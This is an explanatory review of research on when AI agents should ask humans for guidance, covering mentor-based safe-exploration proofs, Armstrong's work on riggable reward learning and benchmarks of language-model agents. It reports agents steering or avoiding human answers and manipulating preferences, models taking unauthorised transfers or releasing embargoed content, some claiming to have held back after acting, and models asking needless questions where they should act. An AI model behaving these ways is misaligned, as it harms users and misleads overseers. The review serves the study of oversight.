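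The 2024 model has safety as its only goal and evaluates the mentor's actions on the situations the agent meets. The 2025 paper adds a reward for doing the job and lets the agent's actions determine which situations come next. There may be infinitely many situations, some of which the agent may never be able to leave.

Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. In "Heaven or Hell", the paper's version of Kosoy's trap, the mentor's first action can lead to Heaven and the agent's to Hell. The agent's regret then grows at every later step, even if it does as well as anyone could in Hell.

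Plaut and colleagues prove that, with the same strategy of asking in unfamiliar situations, the average regret per step and the share of steps with queries both approach zero. The conditions on the mentor's policy are the same, but local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next situation. The researchers believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment without resets.

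The proof relies on the agent never observing its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The payoff could, for example, be the chance that the next situation falls in some chosen region. Applying the guarantee to all such regions shows that the agent reaches nearly the same situations as the mentor, and about as often.

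The researchers then split the lost reward into the part lost by being in worse situations than the mentor would be in and the part lost by acting worse than the mentor in the situations the agent is in. If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, the total loss is at most T + 1 times the regret in the safety model. The factor is large because one early mistake can lose the reward from every later step. In the run of 100 million steps with one number per situation, a 1% safety regret allows a loss of about 1% of the maximum reward.

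### Delegating to a sane advisor

Earlier work on mentors relied on probabilities over possible worlds. Plaut and his co-authors avoid these because the posterior is hard to compute in a complex environment.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose its action, and then observes both the choice and what happens next. The agent starts with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The advisor must also be "sane", meaning it never does anything that destroys long-term value and has at least some minimum chance, ε, of taking the best long-term action. This requirement is weak in a world without such traps, where even an advisor who acts at random is sane.

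The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, since a sane advisor never does anything fatal. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the assistant has two remaining hypotheses about the archive, each with a probability of 50%. Under the first, the advisor deletes such archives one time in ten. Under the second, the law forbids deletion and the advisor never deletes them. The assistant would like to delete the archive, so it delegates the decision to the advisor. If the advisor deletes the archive, the assistant can rule out the second hypothesis. If the advisor keeps it, the probability of the second hypothesis rises only to about 53%, because the advisor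 would usually keep the archive under the first hypothesis too.

Each delegation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, and the agent starts with limited uncertainty, so it can't keep delegating forever. To avoid delegating over remote possibilities, it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off, η. The chance that it drops the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.0001, that is about 1%. The limit on the number of delegations is of the order of ln N ÷ (ηε), which in this example is about 460,000 if ε is 0.1. A lower cut-off would be safer but would raise this limit.

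Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it knows how much reward each state gives and needs the advisor mainly to learn what is safe. An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was closer to the newcomer's proposal. Its agent knows neither the world nor the reward, while the advisor knows both, so the setup is a special case of the assistance game. But its guarantee required the advisor to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* required only that the advisor be sane, but it assumed the agent can observe the reward, so the agent no longer had to learn what was desirable.

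MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announces Kosoy's work, acknowledges that the models rely on many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also mentions a variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that the advisor couldn't handle alone.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among the worlds it considers plausible. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models.

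In the archive case, the assistant gives an 80% probability to the model in which nobody needs the files. If β is 75%, the assistant can consider that model alone, so it deletes them. If β is 95%, it must also consider the model in which somebody does need them. The worst case for deletion is then −100, so the assistant does nothing or hands the decision to the mentor.

To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its current beliefs. It estimates how well that mentor would do in that world, and hands over if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent also hands over if every available plan has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that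 it asks approaches zero.

Their safety result concerns unprecedented events, which can include disasters that nobody thought to describe. For any such event within a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the second model probably stays among those the agent considers, so the worst case for causing the event is 0. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor.

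The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the twin relative to it. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because the agent learns by watching. If this raises w to one half, 99.995% is enough.

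A sufficiently pessimistic assistant would probably avoid good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. For example, it would probably never be the first to delete an archive, even an empty one. It can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. The agent learns to pick heads more than half of the time. A larger obstacle is that the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, and the results on its reward and queries hold only in the limit of infinite time.

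| | What the agent starts with | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A known, learnable class of policies, plus local generalization | Follows one policy from that class | Nearly the mentor's level of safety |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes the best one | Nearly the highest possible reward |
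| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the true world and the true mentor | Avoids the catastrophe in question | At least the mentor's reward eventually, and probably no unprecedented event of its own making |

### What these methods need from the mentor

In all of these models, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving one that the agent proposes. This is safer than asking permission in one respect, because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a mentor might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. For example, a manager could be talked into approving an elaborate reorganisation of the company's servers that they would never have attempted themselves.

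The advantage is smaller if the mentor has to take over halfway through. A mentor who never starts a reorganisation they don't understand may still do damage when they inherit a half-finished one. Mentors could write down their reasoning as they work, so that an agent trained to imitate them would also explain its plans. This would help only if the explanations were accurate and the mentor had time to read them.

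The mentor must also be available. Plaut and his co-authors count questions in their models but assume an immediate answer, which a car approaching a junction may not get. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies irreparable mistakes without a mentor. It presents two impossibility results on the need for caution and its limits, and a cautious algorithm whose average regret approaches zero if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

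It is harder to ensure that the mentor is competent. The agent asks for help in situations that are unfamiliar to it, and many of those will be unfamiliar to the mentor too. A doctor supervising an AI surgeon can help with a complication that the doctor has seen before and the AI hasn't. If the complication is new to both, the doctor's guess is still the standard for judging the agent.

An agent may also lose the protection of asking a mentor if it predicts the mentor's answers instead. Developers of language models often penalise a model for straying too far from the behaviour of a "base policy" trained purely to predict (KL regularization). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that this penalty isn't a reliable way to control an advanced agent if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy.

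Most of these methods give the agent a rule for when to ask, which the newcomer's proposal lacks, but no way to find out what people want. Kosoy's later agent and the pessimist both receive a reward that someone else has specified. The agents that Plaut and his co-authors study learn which actions the mentor takes, but not why. If the manager would delete an archive that the legal department needs, an assistant that also deletes it has a regret of zero.

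## When the AI can influence the answers it receives

The mentors in these models follow a fixed policy, which the agent can't change. Real people are less consistent, and the assistant chooses the wording, the time and the person it asks. A manager might approve "a storage clean-up" in the morning and refuse to "destroy old contracts" in the afternoon, though both phrases describe the same deletion. Stuart Armstrong worked on this problem for several years. Designers want an AI to update on what people say, but he argues that the AI's own actions help to produce what people say, so it isn't an existing fact for the AI to discover.

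### An agent that is rewarded for asking

One obvious safeguard is to make asking worth more than acting without permission. In a comment on Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Rohin Shah constructed a case where this fails. The designer ensures that asking someone whether to try heroin always earns more than giving them heroin. But the agent's first action determines which reward function it ends up with:

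| First action | Response | Reward for giving | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give heroin without asking | A look of ecstasy | 5 | 7 |
| Ask | "No" | −1 | 1 |

Asking is worth 2 more than giving the drug in both rows. But an agent that scores itself by the reward function it ends up with gets 5 for giving it and 1 for asking, so it doesn't ask.

Shah suggested that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward, and update that estimate only after it sees the result. If it thought the two reward functions were equally likely, asking would be worth 4 on average and giving would be worth 2, so it would ask. Armstrong replied that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has already done.

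Shah's fix also has the drawback that the agent places no value on information, because it ignores how its estimate will change. In the archive case, it would do nothing unless the designer had added a bonus for asking. An agent that anticipates its own updates has a reason to ask, but if its learning process is badly designed, it also has a reason to steer the answer.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

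*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines two conditions that a learning process should meet. The process, ρ, assigns each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), based on the complete history h of the AI's actions and observations. The AI chooses its actions by a policy π and has prior probabilities ξ over the possible environments μ, each of which includes how people would answer.

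The process is *unriggable* if, from any point hₘ in the history, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) × [ Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R ]

The part in brackets is the average reward function the AI will have after history h, and the whole sum is the average it expects in advance. If there are two different candidate reward functions, the condition means that the AI's actions can't change the probability it expects to end up giving to either one. The AI can still become more certain, but it can't choose which candidate it comes to favor.

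The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to the reward functions from the environment alone:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the AI is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The banker-and-doctor example shows the difference. In its simplest version, a child asks one parent which career is right and treats the answer as final. The rewards are still 10 for the banker and 1 for the doctor. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents:

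| The child's belief | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With independent answers, the child can't favour either career by choosing whom to ask, but the process is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. η would have to produce both results in the same environment, which no single rule can do.

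If the child already knows that the parents disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. With a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right, asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet under each reward function taken separately, asking the father would have scored 1 more. The child accepts this certain loss to make the easier reward function "correct". The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent accept one.

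The grid-world version, where each step subtracts 0.1, produced two other kinds of bad behaviour. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to hear her say it, because its learning process updated only on answers it had actually received. It scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked, so it valued going straight for the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, this scored −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

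The second result matters more for the newcomer's proposal. If an answer binds the AI only after someone gives it, the AI has a reason not to ask when it can predict an inconvenient answer.

### What the two conditions leave out

An unriggable process can still have bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and plays to lose.

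If the set of possible environments is large enough, an agent with an unriggable learning process behaves exactly like one with some uninfluenceable process, but the equivalent process may involve very odd rewards. In one version for the example where the parents answer independently, the correct reward when both would answer "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor reward function.

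An uninfluenceable process can still be bad. In Armstrong's *Reward function learning* (2018), a robot can ask an adult whether to cook or wash, or ask an infant who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants", "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and "do what the infant says" are all uninfluenceable. A reader of the later paper pointed out that if the process settles on a reward for how much the teacher smiles, the agent can't influence that choice but still has an incentive to influence the teacher.

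*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If you tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If you instead specify the reward someone *would have written* had you never switched the AI on, it learns nothing about that reward by writing the note itself.

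For the archive, the designer could define the objective by the answer the manager would give to a standard form sent at a standard time. The assistant could still ask in other ways, but the replies would count only as evidence of how the manager would have answered the form. In the grid world, the researchers likewise made the mother's answer the standard. When the parents' answers were independent, the repaired agent walked to the mother and averaged 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected 5.2, but earned only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

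The designer has to choose the mother, or write the form, before the AI starts work. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the newcomer's proposal, since much of its appeal is that people can keep correcting the AI. *Reward function learning* extends the warning to almost anything that uses human feedback, including most versions of the approval-directed agent. Armstrong thought a little rigging might be acceptable given these designs' other qualities, and suggested research on measuring and limiting it.

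### Whether a Bayesian can steer its own beliefs

Several people replied to Armstrong that a proper Bayesian learner can't rig anything, because it can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the earlier archive example, the manager's answer would move the chance of need to about 2.6% or 82%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average to exactly the 20% that the assistant started with.

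Suppose the assistant finds a wording that makes the manager say "safe to delete" whether or not anyone needs the files. If the assistant accounts for the effect of the wording, it learns nothing from the answer. The chance that someone needs the files stays at 20% and deletion is still worth −12, so the loaded question is worth nothing. An honest question was worth about 5.6, so the assistant prefers it.

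The argument fails if one part of the system, the planner, chooses actions and another, the estimator, updates beliefs by a fixed rule. Suppose the estimator always lowers the chance of need to 2.6% when the manager says "safe to delete", and the planner can predict that its wording guarantees this answer. The estimated value of deletion will then be 7.2, although its true value is still −12. Shah explained rigging as the result of the planner having information that the estimator lacks. He argued that the best policy in an assistance game can't involve rigging, because a single policy does both the planning and the estimating and is judged by its expected reward under its original beliefs.

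A commenter on *Reward function learning* made the related argument that a question isn't worth asking if the AI already knows what someone will say, because the answer would give it no new information. Armstrong replied that this was "the entire problem" if the program treats the answer as an endorsement instead of a source of information.

The reply therefore holds when the AI is learning about something it can't change, and when its model of people's answers includes the effect of its own behaviour. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) argues that neither condition is easy to meet. An AI needs assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences before it can update. For example, someone who keeps going back to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot probably likes it, unless they owe money to the mobster who owns the place.

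Some reasonable-looking rewards also depend on what people say. For example, an operation may be good for a patient only if the patient consents. An AI with that reward has a reason to obtain consent, even if it updates its beliefs perfectly. To an observer, this looks the same as rigging. The designer would have to define which ways of persuading the patient are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

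Shah agreed with much of this but said that Armstrong had misread the scope of his claim. Shah had argued only that the best policy for an assistance game doesn't rig learning relative to that game's own prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes an AI safe. If the prior or the update rule is bad, the AI may still behave badly, but for other reasons. Armstrong accepted the distinction and warned that "Start at 50–50 and update on what the programmer says" looks like Bayesian learning but is entirely riggable if the AI can affect what the programmer says.

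### Does an AI need our values to know when to ask?

In late 2021, Armstrong and Shah debated how much an AI must already know about human values before it can safely ask about the rest. Shah wanted the AI to act as a well-motivated personal assistant would, explaining the options and, if necessary, asking how to ask. If that didn't settle the matter, it could pick at random or take an average. In an emergency, it would make its best guess.

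Armstrong replied in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* that the proposal's safety depends mostly on the AI being "well-motivated". A hostile AI that had to ask permission would look for ways around the spirit of the requirement. An AI whose only goal was to satisfy the requirement would be no safer, and might fill the universe with imitation humans who kept giving it feedback.

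Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. The AI can't recognise this from the distance alone. It also has to know that people care about cats. Armstrong thought the same was true of wording a question fairly and noticing when someone's preferences are ambiguous. All three are much easier for an AI that already knows what people want, and he doubted they were possible otherwise.

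He considered a simpler trigger, under which the AI starts asking humans how it should question them once it can get whatever answer it likes. But an AI that had this ability from the start would then ask this before every six-centimetre move.

Shah answered by analogy that a person, Alice, can help Bob in all these ways without knowing what Bob would want after long reflection. He thought she could even help an alien. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien's values were very strange, such as a belief that a particular word must never be spoken. Armstrong replied that Alice would first need a theory of how the alien's mind works, or she would project human assumptions onto it. Shah agreed that she should learn this first and be very conservative until she had, but said he would be surprised if a very intelligent Alice couldn't learn it.

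Armstrong had previously shown that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences without further assumptions. That result supports his claim that Alice can't start from nothing, but it doesn't show that she needs anything close to a full account of the alien's values. Shah pointed out in a related discussion that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of knowledge about human values. Knowing that a trapped cat matters therefore looks like the easier part. Getting an AI to act on that knowledge is harder, and so are questions that people haven't settled.

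### Doing nothing when no option looks acceptable

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, proposed that the AI shouldn't have to resolve hard moral questions. It would take an action only if the action passed a list of tests, such as resembling "I'm causing destruction" and "the supervisor wouldn't like this" by less than 1% each. If no action passed, it would do nothing, which would always count as acceptable. It could still make a cup of tea, but it would leave a trolley problem to its supervisor.

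If there is a 20% chance that somebody needs the archive, deletion would presumably fail such a test. The assistant would leave the files alone without having to weigh losing the archive against freeing up storage.

Doing nothing is safe only where delay is harmless. Byrnes left it to people to keep such an AI away from jobs like driving a car or running an electric grid, at least at first. He also wanted the AI to be able to ask whether a doubtful action was acceptable, so that it wouldn't be permanently paralysed. That brings back the danger that it will word its questions to get a favourable answer. His tentative solution was to let the AI decide when to ask but not what to say. A request would send the supervisor a record of the AI's internal state, which the supervisor would examine with interpretability tools (methods for working out what a model is computing).

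Armstrong objected that an action can look ordinary and still have an extraordinary effect. A very capable AI might make a normal-looking video but choose its details for their effect on one particular viewer. "Typical behaviour with typical consequences" would then mean only that an observer saw nothing odd.

This objection depends on who applies the test. Byrnes agreed that if people grade the AI's actions and training rewards high grades, the AI may learn to look acceptable. He preferred an AI that learns the concept of acceptable behaviour and applies it to everything it understands about its own plan, including why it chose each detail. That would rule out the video, provided the AI had learned the right concept and the concept governed its choices. Byrnes didn't claim to have a finished method for achieving either condition.

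He did argue that his approach demands less than learning everything a person values. More complicated social norms would require more examples, such as videos of ordinary life, but motivating the AI to do "what people would find acceptable" should take about the same effort however complicated the norms are. Armstrong thought that an AI able to judge every trade-off in making tea would already need to have learned nearly all of human values.

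### Preferences that change through the asking

Both the Bayesian reply and the definition of uninfluenceable learning assume that the right answer exists before the AI asks. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong wrote that a question can teach the AI about a person's preferences, teach the person about their own preferences, or lead the person to form a new preference, in which case there was no right answer beforehand. He thought these effects couldn't be cleanly separated. People's preferences are so incomplete that some new ones have to be formed this way, but this is also the main way an AI could manipulate people.

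The commenter who had argued from the value of information thought good design could reduce the danger. The part of the AI that learns values wouldn't need to forecast how its questions would change people. It could act on its current best guess and accept whatever changes people made later. This removes a motive for steering people, but their preferences may still shift as a side effect.

Research on people supports Armstrong's description. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews work from psychology and economics and concludes that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

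Choosing can change a preference too. People often like an option more after picking it and less after rejecting it. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An AI that selects questions by how much it expects to learn will probably ask about many such preferences, because the answers are hard to predict. It may then record a firm preference that its own question helped to create.

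People also have preferences at several levels, from momentary wants to practical goals to long-term commitments and values, and a sincere answer may reflect only one of them. For example, a manager may approve a deletion because they want the assistant to stop interrupting, even though the deletion conflicts with their own commitment to keeping good records.

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that alignment should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time, instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. Among other things, they want the changes to be coherent, well informed, protected against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection.

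Endorsement is hard to use as a test when the AI has influenced the person who gives it. Armstrong's example is someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI gently persuade that person to try one. Nobody would let it do the same with heroin, although the person might endorse the result afterwards in both cases. Forbidding the AI to affect anyone's tastes would be no better, because people would then be unable to learn from it. Armstrong concluded that designers have to build their own judgement about the difference between such cases into the AI's update rules. Shah agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this problem.

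## How well language-model agents decide when to ask

The arguments about rigging concern an AI that assigns explicit probabilities to what people might want. Many of today's AI assistants are language-model agents, which have no such probabilities to inspect. A developer builds one by connecting a language model to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser. The model reads the request, then repeatedly chooses to use a tool or ask the user a question, and reads the result, until it judges that it has finished.

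Whether a language-model agent asks a question depends on its training and the developer's instructions. No part of the system has to calculate how useful the question would be. Researchers therefore measure when agents ask by observing their behaviour, usually by removing information from a complete request and checking whether the agent asks for it.

### Facts, intentions and permissions

Suppose a manager tells the assistant to "clear out the old project files". The assistant could be unsure about three things:

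- A fact, such as whether anyone has opened the archive this year. The access logs may settle this without a question.
- The manager's intention. "Old" might mean untouched for two years or belonging to a finished project, and only the manager knows which.
- Permission. The manager may clearly want the archive gone and still lack the authority to delete legal records.

An agent wastes the manager's time if it asks about everything in the logs, but it is guessing if it searches them for the meaning of "old". *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents complete and incomplete versions of the same task, counts only explicit requests to the user for information or permission as clarification, not checks of a tool's result. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. There, a checkpoint blocks a tool call if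 it finds a gap in specification, verification or authority, then sends the case to clarification, a limited check or a handoff.

### Needless questions

Missing information doesn't always call for a question. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into an exact test. Let p be one complete set of preferences that fits everything the user has said, and let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable under p. The agent should act without asking if at least one action is acceptable under every such p:

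⋂ₚ Γ(p) ≠ ∅

Suppose the manager wants one folder deleted but hasn't said whether age or size matters more. If the same folder is both the oldest and the largest, the assistant can delete it without asking. If they are different folders, the assistant should ask, because no single choice suits both possibilities. If the law protects every folder, an answer about age or size won't help, so the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the request, which Li and colleagues call relaxing it.

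Under the rule, as under the value of information, a question is worthless if no answer could change the action. But the rule uses no probabilities and no penalty for interrupting. It would require a question even if there were only one chance in a thousand that the manager cared more about size, as long as that would change the choice of folder.

The benchmark applies the rule to 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment and matching people in pairs. The puzzles come in twos that share the same kind of uncertainty, where one puzzle calls for action and the other for a question or a relaxed request. An exact solver determines the right decision, so no language model has to judge it.

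OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of the puzzles and got both puzzles right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on puzzles where it should have acted without asking. It got about 14% of those puzzles wrong, compared with under 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles that called for action.

The prompt made a considerable difference. On half of the puzzles, the researchers also tried a prompt that spelled out exactly what an answer should contain, and then one that asked for evidence as well, such as the best action under each possible preference. In the folder example, the assistant would name the folder it would delete if age mattered more and the one it would delete if size mattered more.

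| Pairs with both decisions right | Original prompt | Required answer spelled out | Evidence requested too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

Asking the model for evidence probably helps because it makes the model do the comparison that determines whether a question is needed. When the prompt already spelled out the required answer, adding a reminder about intervening helped only a little. Giving the models four candidate answers to choose from helped Astra and Gemini but made Claude worse and nearly doubled its needless interventions.

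In a follow-up on 540 puzzles that needed an intervention, Astra asked or proposed a change, received a reply and reached a correct final action 99% of the time, so it rarely had trouble using an answer. But the puzzles are small and tidy, and the main test gave the models no tools and only one turn. The results are a better measure of a model's judgement about whether to ask than of its behaviour in the middle of a job.

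### Acting when the agent should have stopped

Liu and colleagues tested agents that use tools and found mostly the opposite error. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should do and a version with one change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that makes doing it wrong, harmful or unjustified. The agent passes the altered version if it refuses or asks for clarification without having taken the critical action.

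The change falls into one of eight categories. The agent can notice five of them before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes, or tools that can't do the job. It discovers the other three while working: a tool that fails, evidence that conflicts, or a new risk.

Because both versions are scored together, an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chose at random would get at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop.

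Two models with the same score can have different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks that required action but only 65.4% of those that required restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0% respectively, and was the only model that did better on restraint than on action. In the categories closest to the newcomer's proposal, the best scores were 69.4% when a detail was missing and 53.3% when an action was ambiguous.

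The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the environment. A language-model judge classified 63% of responses as refusals when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and 62% when it only involved producing a report. These results suggest that checking before major decisions doesn't emerge naturally in a capable model. A given model was slightly less likely to succeed at the stopping version of a task if it succeeded at the acting version.

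When an agent should have stopped, its run ended in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no critical action, and refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Carried on and didn't refuse or ask | 19.7% |
| Took no critical action but never said why | 17.8% |
| Took the critical action, or delivered the work, while presenting itself as having held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is the rarest but the most misleading, because the user may believe that nothing has happened. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

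The benchmark counts refusing and asking as equally correct, so a high score doesn't show that an agent asks good questions. Agents also get no answers to their questions. Each model attempted each task only once. A language model wrote the tasks, though three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample of them as well designed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It got 84% of pairs right in the puzzles and under 60% in the tool-using tasks, where it tended to act rather than ask. The same model can apparently be fairly good at judging whether a question is needed when that is the whole task, and much worse when that judgement is only part of the task. This is a reason to doubt that the two studies show a trend from older models asking too little to newer ones asking too much.

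### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Some agents don't ask because they miss the ambiguity, while others notice it and proceed anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, separated these cases using ambiguous questions. Models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked whether it was, but when simply asked the question, they overwhelmingly gave a direct answer. Supplying relevant documents made the questions easier to answer but made the models even less likely to seek clarification.

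This was a test of question answering, but Liu and colleagues saw something similar in agents. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed it. GPT-5.4 read out the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers.

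*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes three ways of failing to clarify an ambiguous term. The agent may silently pick a likely meaning, for instance by assuming that "clean up" a table means deleting every row with a missing value. It may ask a question too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?" Or it may state an invented condition, such as that the data is sorted, and continue. When the agent has only one turn, silent assumption is the most common failure.

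The invented condition is the easiest of the three to mistake for good behaviour. An assistant that writes "I will assume nobody needs the archive" has identified the right question but answered it itself. The manager can still object only if the assistant waits before acting.

An agent that doesn't notice ambiguity needs to get better at detecting it, but one that notices and proceeds anyway needs to act more reliably on what it notices. A developer can also make the agent stop and ask by requiring approval for certain tools, whether or not the model has noticed any ambiguity.

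### How soon the answer has to come

The tests so far treat asking as a yes-or-no choice. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as the agent works. Their starting point is a simple model of commitment. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. Then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

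because the agent can't undo what it has already done. If the assistant learns what "old" means when 60% of its actions so far have depended on a guess, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value.

To test this, the researchers took 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and disabled the agent's ability to ask. They then sent it the missing information after it had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% as many actions as it normally needed. They also ran each task with the complete request and with no clarification. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs.

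The table shows the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real code. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

| When the agent got the information | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
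|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. The benefit of getting missing input declined more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of that input by exploring.

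Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In the code repairs, an answer at 90% was still clearly better than none. Even on MCP-Atlas, a late answer about the goal made practically no difference, and only very late answers about input did noticeable harm. Each column rests on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. It is safer to conclude that early answers are usually better, and that how much better depends on how easily the agent can revise its work, since code is easy to change but a deleted archive may be impossible to recover.

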